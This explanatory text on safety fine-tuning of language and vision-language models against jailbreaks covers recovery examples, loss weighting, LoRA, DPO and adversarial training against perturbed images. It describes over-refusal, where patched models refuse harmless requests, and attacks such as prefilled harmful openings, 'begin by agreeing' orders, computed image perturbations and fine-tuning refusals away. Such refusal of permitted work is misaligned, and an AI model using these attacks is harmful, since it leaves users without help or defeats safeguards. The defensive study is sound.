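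Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat, a text model, began 96.1% of its responses to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when they forced its responses to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training only has to teach it how to begin one.

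The probability of a harmful response h to a request x can be split into two factors:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁),

where h₁ is the first token. Training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking the first factor alone. The second can stay close to 1, and then little holds the model back once it has started to comply. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful response 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

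Their remedy is to train on what they call safety recovery examples. Each one combines a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful response h, and a refusal r. The model learns to produce the refusal after the harmful opening by minimising

−log P(r | x, h₁, …, h_k).

Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. When k is above 0, the response in the parking example would start giving advice on copying the permit, break off mid-sentence and decline. The loss covers only the refusal, because training on the opening advice as well would teach the model to write it.

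Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these examples, together with ordinary instructions. The attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five supplied tokens and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. The method helped less against an attack that adds computed text to the request, where the success rate on the same harmful requests fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. In a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against a reference model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

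Training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses can also affect later tokens, because it lowers the probability of the whole rejected response. How far this effect extends depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared direct preference optimisation, a standard way to train on pairs, with a staged version. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the staged version suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one, averaged over three models.

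Developers can use pairs after supervised fine-tuning. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-ToolKit*, trained vision-language models on 6,000 target responses, then on 18,600 pairs, and finished with reinforcement learning. The safety score of a model with 3 billion parameters rose from 29.4 to 84.4 over all three stages, so this gain doesn't show how much the pairs added.

### Models that notice the danger too late

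Vision-language models sometimes give a full set of harmful instructions and then end with a warning that the activity is illegal. Tang, Xin and colleagues call this delayed safety awareness in *SafetyReminder*. They found that safety-related words in responses from LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B appear mostly at the beginning and end. Harmful and harmless requests were also easy to separate by the models' internal activations at the start of a response, but harder partway through.

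SafetyReminder inserts a reminder while the model is writing, without changing the model's weights. The reminder is a soft prompt, a sequence of four trained vectors that the model processes like tokens but that don't correspond to words. After every 16 tokens, the system adds the soft prompt, and a classifier checks the model's activations for signs of harm. If it finds any, the soft prompt stays in the text and steers the model toward a refusal. Otherwise, the system removes it.

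The training data resembles safety recovery examples, with 256 harmful responses cut off at random points and followed by refusals, along with 256 harmless examples. Across three benchmarks and three kinds of attack, the average attack success rate fell from 76.1% to 5.0% for LLaVA and from 50.0% to 4.7% for Qwen. Refusals of ordinary questions rose from 2.3% to 3.7% for LLaVA and from 3.7% to 4.1% for Qwen.

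When Tang and colleagues trained LLaVA's soft prompt only to make harm detectable in the activations, attacks succeeded 74.7% of the time, only slightly less than the 78.4% with no defence. Training on the refusal text as well reduced the rate to 6.2%. Apparently, a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it unless it has also learned what to write instead.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a related result for text models. Partway through a harmful response, the signal of harm was much clearer at inserted tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn than at the words the model had just written. Both studies suggest that models retain more usable knowledge from safety training than their responses show. However, SafetyReminder has to run during every response, and no one has yet shown that patching a vision-language model's weights would work as well.

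### Who writes the targets

People can notice when the model has misread an image and can judge borderline requests. But reviewers who write hundreds of refusals will probably start repeating the same few phrases. Some useful target responses are also unnatural for a person to write. Qi and colleagues point out that human writers are unlikely to write a response that begins with harmful instructions and then refuses, so a program has to assemble these recovery examples.

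A stronger model can write thousands of detailed targets, but it may not be much safer than the model it teaches. When Ding and colleagues gave InternVL2.5-78B the MIS-easy questions normally, it answered 85.7% of them harmfully. It could write the training targets because the prompt already stated that each request was harmful. Given such a prompt, a model will probably produce a reason even when the request is harmless. If the search for attacks wrongly flags an input, the developer therefore trains on a confident explanation of a danger that doesn't exist.

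The writing model can also describe things that aren't in the picture. Ma and colleagues tried to limit this by giving it the correct risk category instead of asking it to guess. Xia and colleagues had GPT-4o score each target for safety, use of the policy and accuracy about the image, and kept only those with perfect scores. Their paper gives the size of the final dataset as both 1,000 and 11,930, so it is hard to tell how many targets this removed. At OpenAI, the writing model is given the safety policy, and a judge that also has the policy removes unsafe answers. The developers delete the policy from the prompt before training, so that the new model learns to apply it from memory.

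Models also pick up the style of the responses they are trained on. After MIRage training, InternVL2.5-8B answered a question about tennis grip with useful tips, but added reminders about protective gear and age-appropriate advice because the picture showed a child.

The remaining option is to rewrite the model's own bad output. This keeps the target close to the model's normal style and addresses the mistake it made. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) trains a vision-language model to check its first answer against a safety policy and then revise it. When the first answer was already safe, the revision tended to add more about the risks and consequences.

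A rewrite can also keep too much of the original. An edited answer about the parking permit might omit how to copy the seal but still recommend the right paper, and it would look safe next to the first draft. The reviewer should compare it with the request and check whether it still helps someone forge a permit.

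## Mixing the data and training the model

After pairing each adversarial input with a target response, the developer mixes the pairs with benign data and fine-tunes the model on the mixture. The developer must decide how much weight to give each kind of example and which parts of the model to update.

### The training objective

The developer adjusts the model's weights, θ, to minimise

L(θ) = L_adv(θ) + λ · L_ben(θ).

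L_adv is the average loss on adversarial inputs paired with safe targets, and L_ben is the average loss on harmless requests paired with helpful answers. λ sets how much L_ben counts.

Both terms use cross-entropy. For an input x and a target response with n tokens y₁, …, yₙ, the loss is

−(1/n) · Σ log p_θ(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}),

where the sum runs over t from 1 to n. At each position, the model sees the input and the correct target tokens so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is high when it gives the correct token a low probability. As *ACE-Brain-0* (2026) describes, vision-language models usually have no loss on the visual tokens, which only provide context.

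Suppose the target is "I can't help forge a medical certificate", and the unpatched model is about to start giving instructions. Given the words before each token, it might assign a probability of 2% to "I" (a loss of 3.9), 30% to "can't" (1.2) and 90% to "help" (0.1). Training raises the model's score for each correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. That factor is 0.98 for "I" and 0.10 for "help", so most of the learning happens in the first few words, which helps explain why refusals are often shallow.

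Fine-tuning can also easily remove such refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

If λ is too small, the model refuses too much or loses other abilities, and if it is too large, the patch has little effect. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports both problems in Llama-3.1-8B, a text model. Training all the model's weights on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses reduced the success rate of one set of attacks from 18.3% to 0.05%, but also reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test from 54.5% to 9.3%. Adding 12,000 general examples raised the knowledge score to 63.4%, but the attacks then succeeded 15.3% of the time, only slightly less than before the patch.

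### What 5% of the mixture amounts to

In a hypothetical example, a developer mixes 1,000 adversarial inputs found by testers with 19,000 benign examples, so the adversarial inputs make up 5% of the mixture. If each refusal has 40 tokens and each helpful answer has 150, the refusals make up 40,000 of the 2,890,000 target tokens, or about 1.4%.

The patch gets 5% or 1.4% of the weight depending on how the training code averages the loss. The code can average over all tokens, so that long answers count for more, or average within each example first, so that all examples count equally. *What Broke & Why* (2026) discusses the same choice in reinforcement learning and notes that one line of code determines it and that most people don't know they are making it.

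A compromise is to weight each token by 1/√n, where n is the number of tokens in the answer, so that an example's total weight is √n. *Molmo2* (2026) uses a version of this because its training data ranges from one-token multiple-choice answers to video captions of over 4,000 tokens. In *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), switching from token averaging to square-root weighting raised the average vision-language score from 61.81 to 62.54.

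For the invented mixture, the methods compare as follows:

| How the code averages the loss | Weight of the refusals | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|
| Over all tokens | 1.4% | 71 |
| Square-root weighting | 2.6% | 37 |
| Over examples | 5% | 19 |
| Separately for each data set, with λ set to 4 | 20% | 4 |

The last row corresponds to the objective Qi and colleagues used for their recovery examples, which weights the safety term at 0.2 and the benign term at 0.8. Because this objective averages the two sets separately, adding more benign examples doesn't reduce the safety term's weight.

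The refusals' share of the actual loss also changes during training, because it depends on the probability the model assigns to each token. If refusal tokens start with an average loss of 2 and benign tokens with 0.5, the refusals supply 5.3% of the total loss under token averaging. Once the model has mostly learned the refusals and their average loss has fallen to 0.1, they supply about 0.3%, assuming the benign loss stays at 0.5.

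Under token averaging, longer refusals also give the safety data more weight. Replacing the 40-token refusals with 200-token explanations would raise their share of the tokens from 1.4% to 6.6%. An experiment that compares short refusals with long ones may therefore change the weight of the safety data as well as its content.

A developer who wants short refusals to count for more can lower λ or repeat the adversarial examples. Showing each example four times would raise their share of the tokens to 5.3%, but would also make the model more likely to memorise those images.

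### Choosing the benign data

The benign data has to cover the abilities the developer wants to keep. Shayegani and colleagues used 120 to 300 refusals, 1,400 to 2,200 benign examples and 1,548 ordinary examples of locating objects, so refusals made up somewhere between 3% and 9% of each mixture. With the full mixture, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy at pointing to objects only fell from 65.5% to 65.4%. When they removed every example with coordinates from the mixture, accuracy fell to 6.7%.

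Refusals of harmless requests depended on the benign data in a similar way. On MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 15.3% before training and 24.7% after training on the full mixture. When trained without the safety and benign examples that ask for answers in words, it refused 55.0%. When the researchers removed the benign examples that resembled the harmful requests, the model refused every harmless request for a box in their social-bias test.

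Shayegani and colleagues generated the benign answers with the model they were about to patch, and kept only those that were correct and didn't refuse. Qi and colleagues also used the original model's answers. The model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so the benign loss starts low and rises if training changes how the model responds. Training on answers from another source would also teach the model a new style.

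The choice of general data also affects the trade-off. Mou and colleagues mixed the same safety examples with three general datasets, and the one that gave the largest safety gain also caused the largest loss of ability. More safety data isn't always better. *DataRx* (2026) added safe examples while fine-tuning text models on maths problems. With one source of safety data, a few examples greatly reduced attack success, but adding more sometimes raised it again. With another source, larger shares of safety data made the models less safe, probably because the examples were noisy.

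### VLGuard as a baseline

Zong and colleagues built VLGuard from existing image collections, including hateful memes, bad advertisements and photographs of dangerous objects. Its training set has 977 harmful images and 1,023 safe ones. Each harmful image comes with one instruction and a response explaining the problem. Each safe image comes with a harmless instruction and a harmful one, so the set has about 3,000 instruction-response pairs. GPT-4V wrote the instructions and responses.

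The researchers wanted VLGuard to restore the refusals that visual training had weakened, and they tried two ways of adding it. In the first, they fine-tuned the finished model on VLGuard and 5,000 examples from its original training data. In the second, they repeated the visual fine-tuning with VLGuard mixed in, where it made up only 0.3% of LLaVA's data. These are the results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B with all the language model's weights trained:

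| Test | Before | Finished model patched | Mixed into original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed harmful instructions | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| The same, with an order to begin by agreeing | 78.3% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| Harmful instructions written in an image | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safe image with a harmful instruction | 87.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Harmful image | 72.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Harmless prompts that sound harmful, answered | 91.2% | 80.8% | 82.4% |

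The first five rows are attack success rates, so lower is better. In the last row, higher is better. The patch worked very well on inputs like those in VLGuard and less well when the user ordered the model to begin its answer by agreeing, an attack that exploits shallow refusals. Increasing the safety data from 100 to 2,000 images mainly helped against this attack, since a small number was already enough for plain harmful instructions.

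Without the 5,000 helpful examples, LLaVA answered only 41.6% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. Its average score on general vision-language tests barely changed, from 61.4% before training to 61.6% after, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem. Using 5,000 text-only helpful examples instead worked about as well as the original ones.

Li and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with their red-teaming dataset, which covers factual accuracy, privacy and fairness as well as safety. They sampled 1,600 examples, used GPT-4V's answers as targets and fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B for about half an hour on one graphics processor. The 10% improvement mentioned earlier was a rise from 6.27 to 6.88 out of 10 on a 100-item test. GPT-4V also scored the test, which may have favoured a model trained on its answers.

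Later work has qualified both results. Li and colleagues' single score can't show whether a model refuses too much. Newer studies, including those of Shayegani and colleagues and *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), measure excessive refusal separately. VLGuard has a more serious problem. In *SafeGRPO* (2025), Rong, Huang and colleagues used it to fine-tune Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers. The model became safer, but its refusals on MOSSBench rose from 21% to 95%, and its average score on five general benchmarks fell from 78.0% to 16.9%.

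Rong and colleagues blame overfitting to the safety data and the loss of the answer format that the benchmarks require. They don't mention including the 5,000 helpful examples in training, and leaving those out would explain much of the over-refusal. VLGuard's responses also contain no reasoning, so they may be poorly suited to training a reasoning model. Other researchers have since found that VLGuard-trained models can rely on shortcuts in the wording of requests.

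### Patching a finished model or retraining it

Zong and colleagues found that mixing VLGuard into the original training and patching the finished model with it gave similar protection, though mixing kept the model slightly more helpful. Patching a 7-billion-parameter model took less than an hour on two graphics processors. Mixing requires the original data and another full run of visual fine-tuning, so someone who has downloaded only the weights of an open model usually can't do it. A developer who finds new attacks every week will probably patch the finished model and add the accumulated examples to the next full training run.

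When a finished model is patched, the small benign set protects only the abilities it covers. Mixing the safety data into the original training data avoids most of this problem, but the model stays exposed to newly found attacks until the next training run. The added safety data also doesn't cancel out harmful examples in the original data. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) added 500 safe examples to a fine-tuning set that contained harmful ones, and the resulting text model still gave harmful responses to 84.5% of the prompts in one test. Limiting how far training could change the tokens most important for safety reduced that rate to 1.0%.

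Neither approach protects the model's safety training from later fine-tuning, even on harmless data. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Penalising large changes to the first five tokens of each response limited the rate to 3.2%, with almost the same gain in summary quality. A company that lets customers fine-tune its patched model could use a similar penalty.

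### Training all the weights or a small added set

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the parts of the model that the developer trains. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the patched matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a scaling constant. The rank r is usually small. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-1 correction has only 8,192.

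The argument for LoRA is that refusing may require only a simple change to the model, while full fine-tuning also makes many unnecessary changes. Mou and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on text models. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, including those for direct preference optimisation (DPO). Lower attack success and higher maths scores are better.

| Training | Attack success | Maths score |
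|---|---|---|
| None | 40.05% | 71.2 |
| Safe responses, all weights, no general data | 0.05% | 60.4 |
| Safe responses, all weights, with general data | 16.25% | 61.4 |
| Safe responses, LoRA, no general data | 7.80% | 70.2 |
| DPO, all weights, no general data | 15.95% | 66.4 |
| DPO, all weights, with general data | 29.95% | 69.2 |
| DPO, LoRA, no general data | 29.40% | 71.6 |

Mou and colleagues conclude that LoRA patches need no general data. That seems too strong for vision-language models. Their general tests cover knowledge, maths, coding and conversation, but they don't specifically test harmless requests that sound harmful. Those were the requests LLaVA refused when Zong and colleagues trained it on VLGuard alone. (The paper describes that experiment as using LoRA, but some of its figures match the results for full fine-tuning, so it isn't clear which method caused the refusals.)

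Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, also found that LoRA preserved more ability than full fine-tuning. It made three text-only reasoning models about as safe with much less damage to their reasoning, and rank 1 was enough. But the advantage disappeared for an ordinary instruction-following model, the kind on which Mou and colleagues had found a large benefit. Xue and Mirzasoleiman think LoRA works best when the ability being preserved is complex and the new behaviour is simple. They tested plain harmful requests but no jailbreaks, so their results don't show whether rank 1 is enough for a patch against adversarial inputs.

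In Zong and colleagues' tests on LLaVA, LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar protection, but LoRA seemed more sensitive to bad data. After visual training on data that included some harmful examples, the LoRA version complied with 10.6% of typed harmful instructions and the fully fine-tuned version with 6.5%. After the researchers removed the flagged examples, the rates were nearly equal, at 6.0% and 5.8%. Mislabelled responses in a LoRA patch could therefore do disproportionate damage.

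LoRA also leaves the original weights W unchanged, so if a developer releases an open model with the patch as a separate file, anyone can run the model without the patch. Merging BA into W before release prevents this, but people can still fine-tune the refusals away.

### Freezing the image encoder and projector

Developers often freeze the image encoder during safety training, and many freeze the projector as well. Shayegani and colleagues froze both so that training would change the model's responses but not its visual representations. A few hundred refusals are poor training data for an image encoder, and changing the encoder could affect every task that involves an image.

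Training the projector may help a model resist attacks that use harmful images. In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 30,000 preference pairs with the encoder frozen. In a test using images, attacks succeeded 1.64% of the time when they also froze the projector and 0.60% when they trained it. The success rate of text-only attacks barely differed, which fits their suggestion that the projector helps the language model detect harmful content in images. But the percentages seem to correspond to 11 and 4 successes in 672 attempts, so this is weak evidence.

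With the encoder frozen, the language model can only learn to refuse dangers that appear in the image features. If the encoder gives a dangerous picture and a harmless one nearly the same features, the patched model will tend to respond to them in the same way. An attacker can also perturb an image to change its features, and training the language model on ordinary pictures does not make the encoder less sensitive to such perturbations.

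### Training on pairs of responses

Preference optimisation is the main alternative to supervised fine-tuning. For an input x with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β · [ log( p_θ(y⁺|x) / p_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( p_θ(y⁻|x) / p_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] ).

Here p_ref is the probability under a copy of the model frozen before training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how quickly the loss levels off as the gap between the responses grows.

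At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the refusal by 5 and lowers that of the harmful answer by 15. The bracket becomes 20 and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss would be the same if the refusal's log-probability fell by 5 and the harmful answer's fell by 25, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. DPO can therefore make the harmful answer unlikely without making the intended refusal any more likely. Supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the target response, which is one reason to do it before DPO, as *ContraSafe-VL* does.

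Zhang and colleagues built SPA-VL, a preference dataset of 100,788 examples covering 53 kinds of harm. Each example has an image, a question and two responses, which come from a pool of 12 models. GPT-4V chose the better response for harmlessness and helpfulness, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. A classifier still flagged 11.7% of the preferred responses in the training set as unsafe, compared with 42.2% of the rejected ones.

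DPO training on this data lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's average attack success rate on the image test from 20.5% to 0.6%. On AdvBench, a set of typed harmful instructions, it fell from 98.1% to zero. (With a different test setup, Zong and colleagues measured only 6.5% for the same unpatched model on AdvBench.)

Attack success on the image test fell as the training set grew, from 18.8% with about 1,000 pairs to 4.5% with 5,000 and 2.5% with 10,000. The largest set, of 90,000, did no better than 30,000. Variety among the responses also mattered. With about 10,000 pairs from only the three safest models, 32.5% of the typed instructions still succeeded, compared with 0.6% when the pairs came from all 12 models.

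In Mou and colleagues' comparison, DPO generally preserved more ability than supervised fine-tuning but stopped fewer attacks. DPO still needs benign data. When they trained all the weights of Mistral-7B with DPO on safety pairs alone, its score on the knowledge test fell from 56.8% to 0.2%.

For the 1,000 inputs in the invented example, supervised fine-tuning is probably the better first step, because 1,000 pairs may be too few for DPO to work well alone. Creating the pairs would take little work, since the testers have already saved the model's harmful answers. Pairs are more useful when the two responses differ in degree, such as a safe partial answer and one that gives slightly too much detail. Supervised fine-tuning would show the model only the safe answer, while a pair also shows it which similar answer to avoid. The developer should collect new rejected responses from the model after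 supervised fine-tuning, since it may no longer be likely to produce the old ones.

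## Training against altered pixels

Training on past red-team inputs works poorly against pixel perturbations because an attacker can compute a new perturbation after every patch. The main alternative, adversarial training, computes new perturbations against the model's current weights throughout training.

### Why a list of images falls short

LLaVA-1.5 takes images of 336 by 336 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 338,688 values in total. Researchers usually limit how far an attacker may change each value. With a limit of 8/255, a value on the usual scale of 0 to 255 can rise or fall by at most 8, which is hard to see. Even so, the number of possible altered versions of a single image has more than 400,000 digits, and a patch can include only a few thousand of these versions.

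The model treats pixel values as continuous, which makes images easier than text to manipulate by numerical optimisation, according to *ADPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026). An attacker who has the weights can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the probability of a harmful answer. A word can't change slightly, so the same search is harder on text. After a patch, the attacker repeats the calculation on the patched weights.

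Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Aware DPO*, tested ordinary safety training against such attacks. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 200 harmful inputs paired with refusals. The success rate of jailbreak prompts written inside images fell from 22.2% to 0.5%. When the attacker used the model's weights to compute a separate image for each request, the rate fell only from 84.0% to 76.0%.

### The min-max formula

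Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst perturbation within the limit:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ Δ} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

x is an image, δ is the perturbation and y is the response the model should give. Δ contains every perturbation that changes each colour value by at most ε and keeps it within the valid range. E is the average over the training data. The inner step (max) holds the weights θ fixed and searches for the perturbation with the highest loss. The outer step (min) then adjusts the weights to make y more likely on that altered image. Training alternates between the two steps, so the perturbations change as the model does.

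The method comes from image classification, where y is a label such as "cat". Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained classifiers on altered images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues developed the min-max version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017).

In practice, the inner step is a short search that finds a bad perturbation, though not necessarily the worst one. A model that resists this search can still fail against a longer or better one, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the model is safe against every perturbation within the limit.

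### How Adversary-Aware DPO works

Weng and colleagues combined adversarial training with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For an image x and a typed request q, their inner step looks for the perturbation that makes the rejected, harmful answer y⁻ most likely:

δ* = argmax_{δ ∈ Δ} log p_θ(y⁻ | x + δ, q).

Weng and colleagues first train the reference model, the copy that DPO compares against, to refuse under attack, by minimising

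−log p(y⁺ | x + δ*, q) − α · log p(y_ben | x_ben, q_ben).

The first term raises the probability of the refusal y⁺ on the altered image. The second is the usual loss on benign data, weighted by α.

They then freeze the reference model and train the final model with a modified preference loss:

−log σ( β · [ log( p_θ(y⁺ | x + δ*, q) / p_ref(y⁺ | x, q) ) − log( p_θ(y⁻ | x + δ*, q) / p_ref(y⁻ | x, q) ) ] ).

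This loss differs from the ordinary DPO loss only in using an adversarially trained reference and in applying the perturbation to the model in training but not to the reference. Suppose the two models start identical, β is 0.1, and the perturbation lowers the log-probability of the refusal by 5 and raises that of the harmful answer by 10. The bracket is then −15 and the loss is 1.70, whereas ordinary DPO would start at 0.69. The model has to undo the effect of the perturbation to bring the loss down to 0.69.

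The training set had 200 harmful image-text pairs and 500 ordinary ones. The harmful pairs included typed requests with blank images, images with writing in them, and pictures from an image generator. In most experiments, every refusal was "Sorry, I can't do that."

### Results against ordinary safety training

Weng and colleagues tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two of the attacks used the weights. One computed a single pattern to use with all 200 test requests, and the other computed a separate image for each. Three further attacks needed no access to the weights, including one that paired a text jailbreak with a related picture. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

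| Training | One pattern for all requests | One image per request | Text jailbreak with picture | General answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 84.0% | 42.0% | 59.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.0% | 76.0% | 27.1% | 53.6 |
| Ordinary DPO | 12.0% | 33.0% | 9.6% | 54.4 |
| DPO with the new reference only | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 47.7 |
| DPO with the new loss only | 7.5% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 51.6 |
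| Adversary-Aware DPO (both) | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 48.2 |
| Both, with reasoned refusals | 2.5% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 57.7 |

The first three result columns are attack success rates. The last column is a score on LLaVABench, a set of 60 open-ended questions about images. Higher LLaVABench scores are better.

In the other four models, Adversary-Aware DPO reduced the success rate of the per-request attack to between 0% and 9.0%, compared with 6.0% to 33.5% for ordinary DPO. For LLaVA-1.5, the new reference model accounts for most of the reduction. For InternVL2-8B, each change on its own left the rate at about 20%, and the two together reduced it to 9.0%. Weng and colleagues don't report how well the adversarially trained reference model performs before DPO, so it isn't clear how much the preference stage adds.

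They conclude that ordinary safety fine-tuning is weaker against attackers who have the weights than against those who don't. This is clearly true of LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2 under the per-request attack, but not of every model, so a developer can't assume that the attack with the most access will be the most successful. After ordinary DPO, the per-request attack succeeded against LLaVA-1.6-7B 7.0% of the time, compared with 27.1% for the text jailbreak. Against Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it succeeded 7.5% of the time, compared with 23.5% for a set of attacks that use harmful pictures.

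The defence may also be weaker than the near-zero rates suggest. The paper gives no value for the limit ε, so a reader can't tell whether the test attacks were stronger than those in training. Its tests use existing attack methods, and an attacker who knew about the defence might design a better one.

### The cost in usefulness and computing

Adversary-Aware DPO lowered all five models' LLaVABench scores by 10 to 16 points. Multiple-choice scores hardly changed. Some models also got worse at reading text in images. LLaVA-1.6's score on a 1,000-question test of this skill fell from 500 to 433.

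Much of this loss probably comes from the stock refusals. Supervised fine-tuning with the same refusals and no perturbations reduced Qwen2-VL-7B's LLaVABench score from 88.0 to 74.6, nearly as low as with Adversary-Aware DPO (74.2). When Weng and colleagues replaced the stock refusals with reasoned ones written by GPT-4o, the loss shrank to 1–4 points in all five models, and the per-request attack still succeeded at most 7.0% of the time. LLaVABench is small, but the improvement is consistent enough to make reasoned refusals the sensible default here.

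The inner search makes training slower. These are the times for one training iteration:

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary DPO | Adversary-Aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28 s | 45 s | 227 s |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 31 s | 84 s | 396 s |

Adversary-Aware DPO takes about five times as long as DPO per iteration, and it needs an extra stage to train the reference model. This is manageable with 200 harmful examples, but the extra time would matter more to a developer who repeated the process every week on a growing set of attacks. The paper's experiments took at least 2,400 GPU hours in total.

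Weng and colleagues also tried an inner search with only one step, which takes less compute, using the new loss but not the new reference. Against the per-request attack, it protected LLaVA-1.5 slightly better than the full method did and the other three models slightly worse. The largest difference was in InternVL2, where the attack succeeded 26.0% of the time, compared with 19.0% under the full method. They also tried perturbing the language model's internal activations, which could in principle cover attacks through text as well. LLaVA-1.6 kept more of its general ability this way than after training on altered pixels, but the per-request attack succeeded 10.5% of the time, compared with 0.5%.

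*Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) also trains against computed perturbations, but applies them to token embeddings, the vectors the language model receives. *E²AT* (2025) trains on altered images and adversarial text together, and reports better protection than training on either alone.

### Training the response or the activations

In all of these formulas, the loss depends on the probability of a response. In *DAVSP*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of supervision leads to shallow alignment. In their example, a model says it can't help with hacking a bank account but then describes how someone might start.

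Their criticism is aimed at a different defence, which adds a protective pattern to every image before the model receives it. Earlier versions of this defence changed the image's own pixels, which made ordinary answers worse. *DAVSP* shrinks the image and places a trained border around it. It also trains the border mainly on the model's activations. The researchers subtract the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, which gives a direction v. For an input with activation h, the score s = v · h should be high if the request is harmful and low if it isn't. The loss for each input is

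max(0, μ⁺ − s) for a harmful request, and max(0, s − μ⁻) for a harmless one,

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average scores of the two groups before training. The loss is zero once an input is on the right side of its threshold, because pushing harmless requests further had damaged the model's answers. A second, response-level term remains in the total loss.

The criticism applies only partly to Adversary-Aware DPO. Preference training lowers the probability of the whole harmful response, and Weng and colleagues found signs of a deeper change in LLaVA-1.5. In the original model, attacks moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. After Adversary-Aware DPO, these activations stayed closer to the harmful group. Supervised fine-tuning did not have this effect. The evidence comes from plots of a few directions in the activations, so it is suggestive at best.

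*DAVSP* assumes that the attacker can only send queries and receive answers. The border would do little to protect a model with public weights, since anyone running the model could leave the border out.

### Correct answers on altered images

Perturbations can also make a model misread a harmless picture. Liu and colleagues designed AdPO, which is a different method from Adversary-Aware DPO, for this problem. Their goal is correct answers rather than refusals, and they train only the image encoder.

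AdPO's inner step searches for the perturbation that moves the encoder's features furthest from those of the original image. The model then describes both images. AdPO treats the description of the original as preferred and the description of the altered image as rejected, so it needs no human labels. A second term raises the probability of the correct description when the model receives the altered image. To reduce computation, Liu and colleagues trained the encoder alongside a language model with only 450 million parameters, then moved the encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B.

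The table compares the accuracy of AdPO, the original encoder, and FARE on general questions about images and on questions about text in images. FARE is an earlier method that keeps the features of altered images close to the original ones.

| Encoder | General, unaltered | General, attacked | Text, unaltered | Text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.5% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 71.7% | 23.0% | 31.9% | 9.1% |
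| AdPO | 73.6% | 37.6% | 35.5% | 17.6% |

AdPO loses very little accuracy on unaltered images, but it still answers only about half as many general questions correctly under attacks that change pixels by up to 4/255. With a limit of 16/255, its accuracy on these questions fell to 14.9%.

AdPO may also help against jailbreaks. In a test with 40 harmful prompts, a perturbed image raised the number of successful jailbreaks against the original model from 14 to 25. With AdPO, there were 8 successes with or without the perturbation. The test is small, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may overstate the protection. A better encoder can stop an altered image from suppressing the model's existing refusals, but the developer still has to train the missing ones, such as refusals for the 8 prompts that worked without any perturbation.

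Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, later used a stronger combination of attacks and found that AdPO's protection was about as limited as FARE's. When they applied adversarial training to LLaVA with its ordinary encoder frozen, average accuracy on unaltered images fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the strongest attack stayed at zero. When they started with an encoder already adversarially trained on a huge set of captioned images, accuracy under attack rose from 25.9% to 30.2%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 51.9% to 49.4%.

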